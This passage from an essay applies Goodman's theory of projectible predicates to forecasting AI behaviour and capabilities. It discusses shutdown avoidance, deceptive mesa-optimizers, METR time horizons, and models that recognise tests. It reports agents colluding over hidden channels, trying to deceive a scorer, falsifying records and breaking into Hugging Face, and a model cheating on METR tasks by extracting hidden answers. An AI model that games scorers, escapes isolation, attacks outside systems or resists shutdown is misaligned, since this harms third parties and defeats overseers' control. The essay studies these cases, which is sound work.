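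## The case for projecting "agent" and "optimizer"

Anyone who wants to predict what a trained model will do needs a better description than "software". People who expect AI systems to escape human control usually call them agents or optimizers, often without distinguishing the two. An agent's behavior can be predicted from its goals and beliefs, whereas an optimizer searches among options for those that score highest on some objective. A chess program is both, but being one does not require being the other. A dog that scratches at the door to get out is an agent, whether or not its brain compares and scores options. A program that works out the cheapest way to load a fleet of lorries is an optimizer, but ascribing beliefs to it would not help anyone predict its output.

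Goodman discussed neither "agent" nor "optimizer", but one can apply his rules to both. People have always predicted each other from goals and beliefs, and hunters and farmers predict animals in much the same way. The method works for firms too, as when travellers expect airlines to raise fares before a holiday. Strictly, most of these predictions entrench "person", "animal" and "firm" rather than "agent", since few people projected anything about agents in general before the twentieth century. But "agent" can inherit entrenchment from a parent predicate such as "class of things with goals", which also applies to the class of people and the class of animals.

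"Optimizer" has a long record too, though its record as a description of what goes on inside a mind is weaker. Mathematicians have looked for maxima and minima since the seventeenth century, and in 1947 George Dantzig devised a method, still used by engineers, for finding the best of a vast number of possible plans. In this work, a person writes down the objective. Economists also describe consumers and firms as maximizing something, but Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that this need only mean that they behave as if they did, much as a good billiards player behaves as if he had solved the equations. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people mostly stop searching once they find something good enough. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky was already defending "optimization" as a basis for forecasts about AI, but whether trained networks fit the description got little attention until about 2019.

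### Predicting from goals and beliefs

In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. One is to work out the physics of its circuits, and another is to study the design of its program. The easiest is to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position and will choose the best move it can find. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone who takes it works out what the system ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and then what its goals are. They then predict that the system will act rationally on those beliefs and goals.

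Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts what a system does, the system really has beliefs and goals, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. One objection is that the method applies too easily, since one can say that even a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it can do so by standing still. Dennett answered that this description predicts nothing about the lectern that we didn't already know, whereas someone who ignores a chess computer's goal is much less able to predict its moves.

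In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turned this answer into a measurement. They ask how much better one can predict a system by assuming a particular goal than by guessing. In the simplest case, a system repeatedly chooses between two doors with food behind one of them. If it picks the food in a share *q* of the trials, and *q* is at least one half, then assuming that it wants food improves each prediction by this many bits:

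$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The gain is 0 if the system finds the food in half the trials, 0.28 if it does so in 80 per cent and 1 if it always does.

But a high score does not identify the goal. If the food was behind the left door in every trial, "It wants food" and "It wants to go left" fit the record equally well. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. Every training level had fitted both goals, just as the emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". So someone who correctly calls a system an agent still has to choose which goal to project.

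### Why different goals might lead to the same means

Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later Nick Bostrom, argued that some predictions about agents hold whatever their goals are. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy or computing power, and a system that no longer runs usually can't do anything more for its goal. An agent that understands this will therefore tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if it values neither for its own sake. They argued that, for the same reason, such an agent will also tend to improve its own abilities and try to stop others from changing its goals.

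A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose that a system can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it choose among *n* others. If each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the one it likes best, then:

$$P(\text{carrying on is better}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With nine other outcomes, this is 90 per cent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021.

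The calculation assumes that all goals are equally likely, but training does not pick goals at random. The answer also changes if one counts "off with the work finished" and "off with the work unfinished" as two outcomes rather than one, and the mathematics doesn't determine which count is right. This is Goodman's problem again, so the argument needs support from observed agents.

Much of what people have observed supports it. People with very different ambitions nearly all want money, firms keep reserves and fight hostile takeovers, and many animals defend a territory. But Pacific salmon die after spawning, a honeybee usually dies when she stings a mammal, and film producers often set up a company for a single film. These exceptions suggest that the agents we know protect themselves largely because those that didn't left few descendants or went bankrupt. Salmon and bees give up their lives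 where doing so helps their offspring or relatives.

An AI agent may have no such history. It is often one of thousands of runs of the same model, it stops when its task is over, and its operators can start another copy from the same weights. Training may reward it for finishing tasks, which requires access, information and computing time, but there is less reason to expect it to be rewarded for running as long as possible. The record of familiar agents is therefore better evidence that AI agents will gather resources than that they will protect themselves.

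In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a version of the argument that depends less on what agents are like in general. They expect the goals of powerful AI systems to conflict with ours because resources are scarce and because people plan to control such systems. Our own plans would then be part of an AI system's reason to resist us. They suggest that people could lower the risk by creating conditions in which AI systems are content to coexist with us. If this is right, the agents' circumstances matter as much as their being agents.

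### Optimizers that training might produce

Training a network is a kind of optimization, since it searches for weights that give a low error. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues asked what would happen if the trained network carried out a search of its own. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. The objective of its internal search could differ from the training objective. They compared this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who plan ahead and often use contraception.

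The difference might not show during training. A learned optimizer that aimed at something else, and understood that its developers would retrain it if they noticed, would have a reason to behave well until it was deployed. Hubinger and colleagues could not point to an existing network of this kind, and presented their argument as an account of what might happen and under which conditions.

There is some evidence that trained networks can look ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined a strong chess network as it chose moves without a separate search program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. However, chess rewards looking ahead in every game and has one fixed objective. The result is good evidence that training can produce something like a search, but weaker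 evidence that it has done so in a language model, and it does not show what such a model would search for.

Many people assumed that a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward follows good behaviour, would come to seek reward. Turner argued against this in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a basic form of the method, a system in situation *s* takes action *a* and receives reward *R*, and the training procedure then changes its weights $\theta$ by:

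$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If *R* is positive, the action becomes more likely. The reward determines how strongly the procedure reinforces what the system just did, but the system need not represent the reward or want it. Turner compares this with people, whose brains also learn from reward but who often avoid heroin because they know what it would do to them.

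His argument shows that a system trained with reward will not necessarily maximize its reward, but some systems might still seek it. A language model can read about how developers score such models, and if attending to the score has helped it in training, the same formula will reinforce that attention too. So if we know only that training used a reward, we cannot tell which objective to ascribe to the resulting system, or whether it has one.

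### Measuring how far language models pursue goals

A model that fails to reach a goal may lack the ability, or it may not be using the abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The researchers measured each model's abilities on small subtasks, then gave it larger tasks that required it to gather information, think hard and carry out a plan. For example, a model might measure a block carefully when that is its only job, but measure it once and hurry on when the job is to build a tower. Since the model could have measured more carefully, the difference counts against its goal-directedness, not its ability.

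Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when gathering information. This counts against assuming that every language model determinedly pursues whatever goal it receives. But the test dates from early 2025, and developers have since trained models specifically to persist. Goal-directedness seems to depend on training, so a low score for one generation of models is poor evidence about the next.

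Like earlier tests, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, and varies the surroundings and the structure of the goals to see whether the behaviour holds up. It also trains small programs, called probes, to read from the model's internal activity where the model takes things to be and which steps it plans next. These readings let researchers check whether the agent acts sensibly given its own picture of its surroundings, even if that picture is wrong. Probes could also help to choose between goals that fit the same behaviour. If the system in the coin game kept track of where the wall was but not the coin, that would be a reason to ascribe to it the goal of reaching the wall.

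### Whether errors look like pursuit of a wrong goal

If advanced AI systems were optimizers with the wrong objective, we should expect their errors to be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by putting each question to a model at least 30 times, as a rule, and dividing its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

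$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A model that makes the same mistake every time has an incoherence of 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average has an incoherence of 1.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave. In every case, the errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent.

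Larger models did better overall but were not always more coherent. As models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed as scattered or became more so on the hardest ones, though that trend is noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a simple optimizer, one step at a time. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

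These results count against the picture of a language model as a precise optimizer, but the measure needs careful reading. The software repairs show why. Hägele and colleagues scored each repair by which of a set of automatic tests it passed. For a single test that a model passes with probability *p*, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, so on any one test the incoherence is simply the pass rate:

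| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

So a model that usually succeeds will look incoherent on that test when it fails, and a model that never passes will look perfectly coherent, whether it is sabotaging the software or just doesn't know how to fix it. Low incoherence is therefore not in itself evidence of a goal. This effect can't easily explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts, though, because the two groups had similar average scores.

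Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly what the developers wanted. But where training rewards something else, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. Jackson's condition limits how far one can project the result, because by the researchers' own account the errors might have been less scattered if training had rewarded the wrong thing. The findings are therefore weak evidence about systems whose training did.

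### Predicting a model from the character it plays

AI systems learned from human writing, though they did not go through the natural selection that shaped animals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that learning from human writing makes these systems predictable in partly human terms. To predict the next words of novels, speeches and online arguments, a language model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters think and act. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this account, one can predict a chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

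Some odd results of training fit the account well. Researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code without telling the user, and it began to express wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. This did not happen when they changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. Someone who describes both models as "trained to write insecure code" will expect them to behave alike. Marks and colleagues instead ask what sort of person would write the code in each case. Someone who does it secretly is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is following instructions.

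Research on models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* describes a direction in this activity that corresponds to how much a model behaves like the Assistant. The researchers found nearly the same direction in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, where it was associated with human roles such as therapist, consultant and coach. Pushing the activity along this direction changed how readily a model took on other characters.

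If the account is right, it supplies a mechanism of the kind Boyd asked for. Human traits go together in the training text, and a model that has learned to predict the text will tend to reproduce them together. An AI system might then resist being switched off because the characters it learned from would resist, without having worked out that survival serves its goals. In an example from Marks and colleagues, someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They think nothing in its training would have encouraged that goal, but it is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI.

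They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to toss a coin and set one of two tasks depending on the result. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude had tended to prefer in other tests, and tails meant a request to plan a mass poisoning. The message broke off just before the result. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before its training as an assistant usually split about evenly between the two outcomes.

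The preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant was not meant to write. One explanation is that the underlying model has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. Another is that training the model as the Assistant also affected how it writes the other speaker's lines. Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment decides between them. They add that networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go pursue victory without having learned any human character, so the character account may fit less well as developers do more of that kind of training. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, though they describe that as an impression rather than a measurement.

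### What would have predicted the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a rare chance to compare these descriptions with events that nobody staged. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

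OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents exercises in breaking into test software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

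Within hours, the agents had found a general method for working out the hidden string in any exercise. They could have submitted the string for full marks, but they had read a paper about the exercises and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them unless they had used the intended flaw. The agents spent the following days trying to deceive this check, which METR understands OpenAI did not run, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked.

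This is strong evidence for the intentional stance. Someone who predicted the agents' behavior only from the real scoring rules would have expected them to submit the string and stop. To predict what they did, one has to ascribe to them the aim of passing and a false belief about what passing required. The prediction "it will maximize its score" fails if "score" means the one OpenAI used, but does much better if it means the one the agents expected.

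METR also had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 of them, and this was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. These figures are uncertain because METR did not check the sorting in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The general finding is also supported by the agents' joint work before the attack, much of which concerned the scorer.

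The agents' behaviour fit the argument about shared means better on resources than on survival. They collected passwords, internet access and control of other computers, which would have been useful for almost any purpose. But some also agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scoring. Many of them believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the answer, so they had little to lose. Even so, this willingness to sacrifice their runs looks more like the behaviour of worker bees than of solitary animals, and nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model.

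The agents were inconsistent as optimizers. One had prepared an experiment on the scoring process but dropped it after estimating that the risk to its own result outweighed a small possible gain, as one would expect of a system that compares options by their expected score. Another agreed to give up a very large remaining budget for the benefit of the group after others urged it to. Each decision fits some objective, but the two objectives differ, and nobody could have inferred either from the word "optimizer".

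The character account helps explain how the agents behaved towards one another. They apologized for false alarms, took on assignments and put pressure on reluctant volunteers. One asked the others whether it should email a researcher to request access to some data, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person, even though the group was in the middle of a break-in. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one that carried on justified this by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. People in groups make excuses like this. But if we had projected "helpful, harmless assistant", we would have expected many more agents to refuse or tell a human. METR found only a handful that considered alerting anyone, and none that did.

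It is easy to find goals that fit the agents' behavior once one knows what they did, so a fairer comparison uses what people expected beforehand. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately to steal the answers, and she did not expect the scale, the organized messaging, the sacrifices or the attempts to falsify records. She already thought of AI systems as agents that might cheat, which led her to expect cheating, but she did not predict what the agents were after or that they would cooperate.

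Six months earlier, *The Hot Mess of AI* had also predicted that AI failures would look like industrial accidents. Hundreds of agents working for days towards the same unwanted end do not fit that description. This does not refute Hägele and colleagues, because they had made an exception that covers impossible exercises with a score attached. They had also found that combining many attempts at a question makes the errors more consistent. The agents' messages may have had a similar effect, since agents checked each other's results and corrected bad guesses.

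The narrower predicate "agent that others judge by a score it can influence" would have supported better predictions than "agent". People whose pay or reputation depends on a measure often try to improve the measure instead of what it stands for. In 2011, state investigators in Georgia named 178 teachers and principals in Atlanta's schools who had taken part in cheating on tests, in many cases by correcting pupils' answer sheets. Some had organized the cheating in groups, and others went along because their colleagues did. The narrower predicate applies to those teachers and to OpenAI's agents, and its past cases would have given reason to expect both the agents' interest in the scoring and the falsified records.

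Facts about the agents' training would have helped even more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, according to the company's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI as identifying patterns of misbehaviour that include exploiting flaws in how a task is scored and persisting with tasks that seem impossible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI also found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. That fits Turner's account, on which training strengthens whatever earned the reward, whether or not the developers intended it.

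The Next Web reports that OpenAI already knew in late May that models in its tests were getting onto the open internet, and that a second alert on 27 June led staff to an improvised message board. By then the hypothesis "Agents in isolated tests stay isolated" had been violated, so Goodman's rules would have removed it before anyone compared entrenchment. A forecaster could then have projected "Agents trained like these use any channel they can find" onto the July exercises, although its predicates were only weeks old.

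## Predicates first measured on AI systems

The hypothesis that agents trained in a certain way will use any channel they can find drew all its support from AI systems. Some researchers want more forecasts to be made this way. They measure a property such as an error rate on a series of AI systems and project it onto the next one, without asking whether AI is more like a dynamo or a person. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats this as a separate research field and argues that predictability should come before performance. One of its examples describes six imaginary self-driving systems that each drive properly in 62.5 per cent of conditions. One mostly fails on winding roads and another in fog, while two fail in no simple pattern. The average alone would not distinguish the six, so a forecaster who measures AI directly still has to choose what to measure.

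### Training loss

The oldest of these measures is training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss fell along smooth curves as models, data and computing power grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. Kaplan's group also concluded that a developer with more computing power should spend most of it on a larger model and relatively little on more text. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that the two should grow in step. For a model with *N* adjustable weights, trained on *D* tokens, they estimated:

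$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.99. About the same amount of compute could train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Hoffmann's group trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. The result contradicted the earlier advice about model size, but it added another successful projection to the record of "training loss".

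In 2023, OpenAI went further and predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It reported that the prediction was accurate. No outsider could check this, but few forecasts about AI have extrapolated so far with such accuracy.

The formula is less secure when extrapolated far beyond the data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's data from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They got 1.82 instead of 1.69 for the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. The two fits differ by only about 0.04 for Chinchilla, but their limits differ by 0.13, more than twice the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla. Once again, much the same evidence supports predictions that diverge outside the tested range.

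Developers still take loss seriously. According to the commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity is $e^L$, so a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics. Developers apply it after training the base model, so two systems with the same base loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Few people outside a laboratory need a forecast of loss, although it is the easiest of these quantities to predict.

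### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Measuring abilities people care about, rather than loss, requires scoring models on tasks. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tests on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right until they reached about 13 billion weights. If abilities appear this suddenly, a forecaster who studies smaller models may get no warning.

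Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the score. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets a whole answer of *k* digits right with probability $p^k$:

| Each digit right | All five digits right | All ten digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
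| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

The steady improvement in the left-hand column becomes a long flat stretch and then a steep climb in the right-hand one. Schaeffer's group rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes each answer needed to be correct, and the jump largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scores that give no partial credit. Small tests exaggerate the effect, since a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

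"Gets the digits right" and "gets the answer right" are compatible here, because one can calculate either score from the other. It is a mistake to project the flat part of the "gets the answer right" curve as a fact about what language models can do. But that score, which rises abruptly, is often the one that matters, since an accountant cannot use a total with only four of its five digits right. People can use the smoother score to predict the jump only if they know how many steps have to go right, and nobody knows that number for a task such as running a research project.

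Some jumps in ability may also be real. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their training loss fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In their experiments, models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. If that holds generally, loss is a better predicate than model size for predicting when an ability will appear, but a forecaster still can't infer the threshold from models that haven't reached it.

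### Time horizons

METR chose a measure that people outside the field could understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long the AI system works, which is usually much less.

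METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time, a method that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon, one can write the curve as:

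$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

If *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Putting both figures into the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 0.58, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. The same curve would put the 99 per cent horizon at around seven seconds. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. It is therefore misleading to say that the model "can do five-hour tasks", since it fails at about one in five half-hour tasks.

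METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a task has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The professionals timed on these tasks, like the models, start with little background, so their times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of someone who knows the project.

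In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 (METR 2026). The change lowered its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. This steepened the trend, although the models were the same. The last column below applies each rate from the larger suite to Claude Opus 4.5, whose revised horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes.

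| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Projected horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

All three projections use the same predicate and differ only in the starting date. Some have already been tested. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and called the result on-trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

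That measurement fits all three trends, although it seems to favour the fastest. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and at that date the three rates would have given about 7, 8 and 10 hours. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes all three values. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains why the interval is so wide. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

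### Three horizons from the same runs

The next difficulty was about what counts as success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model under the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

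| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

At the doubling time since 2023, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about twenty months, so the choice of counting rule changes the result as much as twenty months of progress would. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

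This is closer to the emerald case than anything in the dispute over "technology" and "agent". The same runs lead to different predictions depending on whether one projects "solves the task as intended" or "gets the scorer to accept its answer". For models that never cheat, both predicates are true of the same runs. Goodman's rule favours the first because employers have always generalized about honest work and would not say that a contractor who stole the answer had completed the job.

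The low figure is also flawed, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly, and counting the run as a failure treats unwillingness as inability. Leaving the runs out avoids this mistake but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five working years. The cheating was the most useful result for someone who wanted to know how such models would behave when scored. A month later OpenAI's agents, a few of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked.

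### Harder tasks and real work

METR has since changed what it measures. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and rating conceptual arguments. In November it updated the time-horizon chart, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

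Critics had long complained that METR's original tasks were unlike real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks rarely penalize mistakes or involve other agents, and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR had acknowledged most of the differences between its tasks and ordinary jobs, and had found that models do worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend carries over to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. This is some reason to project the growth rate beyond software, but no reason to project the number of hours.

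The best evidence about real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's own agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

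METR's formula can turn these figures into horizons, although OpenAI did not do this and two points per month are very few. If we take three and six hours as roughly the middle of each range, the 50 per cent horizon rose from a little under an hour to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. That is close to METR's long-run pace, but from a far lower level. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. These 80 per cent estimates are rough at best, because they lie well outside the task lengths that OpenAI reported, but they are consistent with Naam's criticism of influential forecasts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that at 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply. So for this work, someone will report rapid progress if they project "succeeds half the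 time" but very little if they project "succeeds four times in five".

### The Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has a way round the ceiling of any one test. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. The method gives each model *m* a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, and chooses the values that best fit all the scores together:

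$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

As with school exams of different difficulty, two models can be compared even if no single benchmark suits both, as long as other models link the benchmarks. The index can therefore keep rising after the easier tests have become useless. Its weakness is that a point on it, unlike an hour of work, has no meaning outside the benchmarks.

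Much now depends on a projection of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up its own development there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

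The trend depends on which models one includes. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that hard to defend. Those models are relevant evidence because the company uses them, but outsiders cannot test them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

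The figure "1.9 times as fast" also depends on treating every point on the index as an equal step. The formula makes the points equal in one sense, since each point changes the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. Another scale could rank every model in the same order and show more acceleration or none. The finding is still informative, but a forecaster who projects it should have some other reason to think that equal steps on the index mean equal steps in research ability.

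Some forecasters convert index scores into hours to extend METR's chart past its ceiling. Naam objects that the resulting horizons greatly exceed what OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. The conversion has a track record only where both measures exist, mostly for horizons below 16 hours and on tasks that a program can score.

### Models that recognize a test

All these measurements concern what AI systems can do. People also test whether the systems behave well, for instance whether they deceive a user when that would help them finish a task. A system's ability to recognize a test could undermine these results. We can call a response "testgood" if the model thinks it is being tested and behaves well, or doesn't think so and behaves badly. If the model recognizes every test, each good result is an instance of both "The model's responses are good" and "The model's responses are testgood".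 The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about how the model will behave when people use it and it doesn't think it is being tested.

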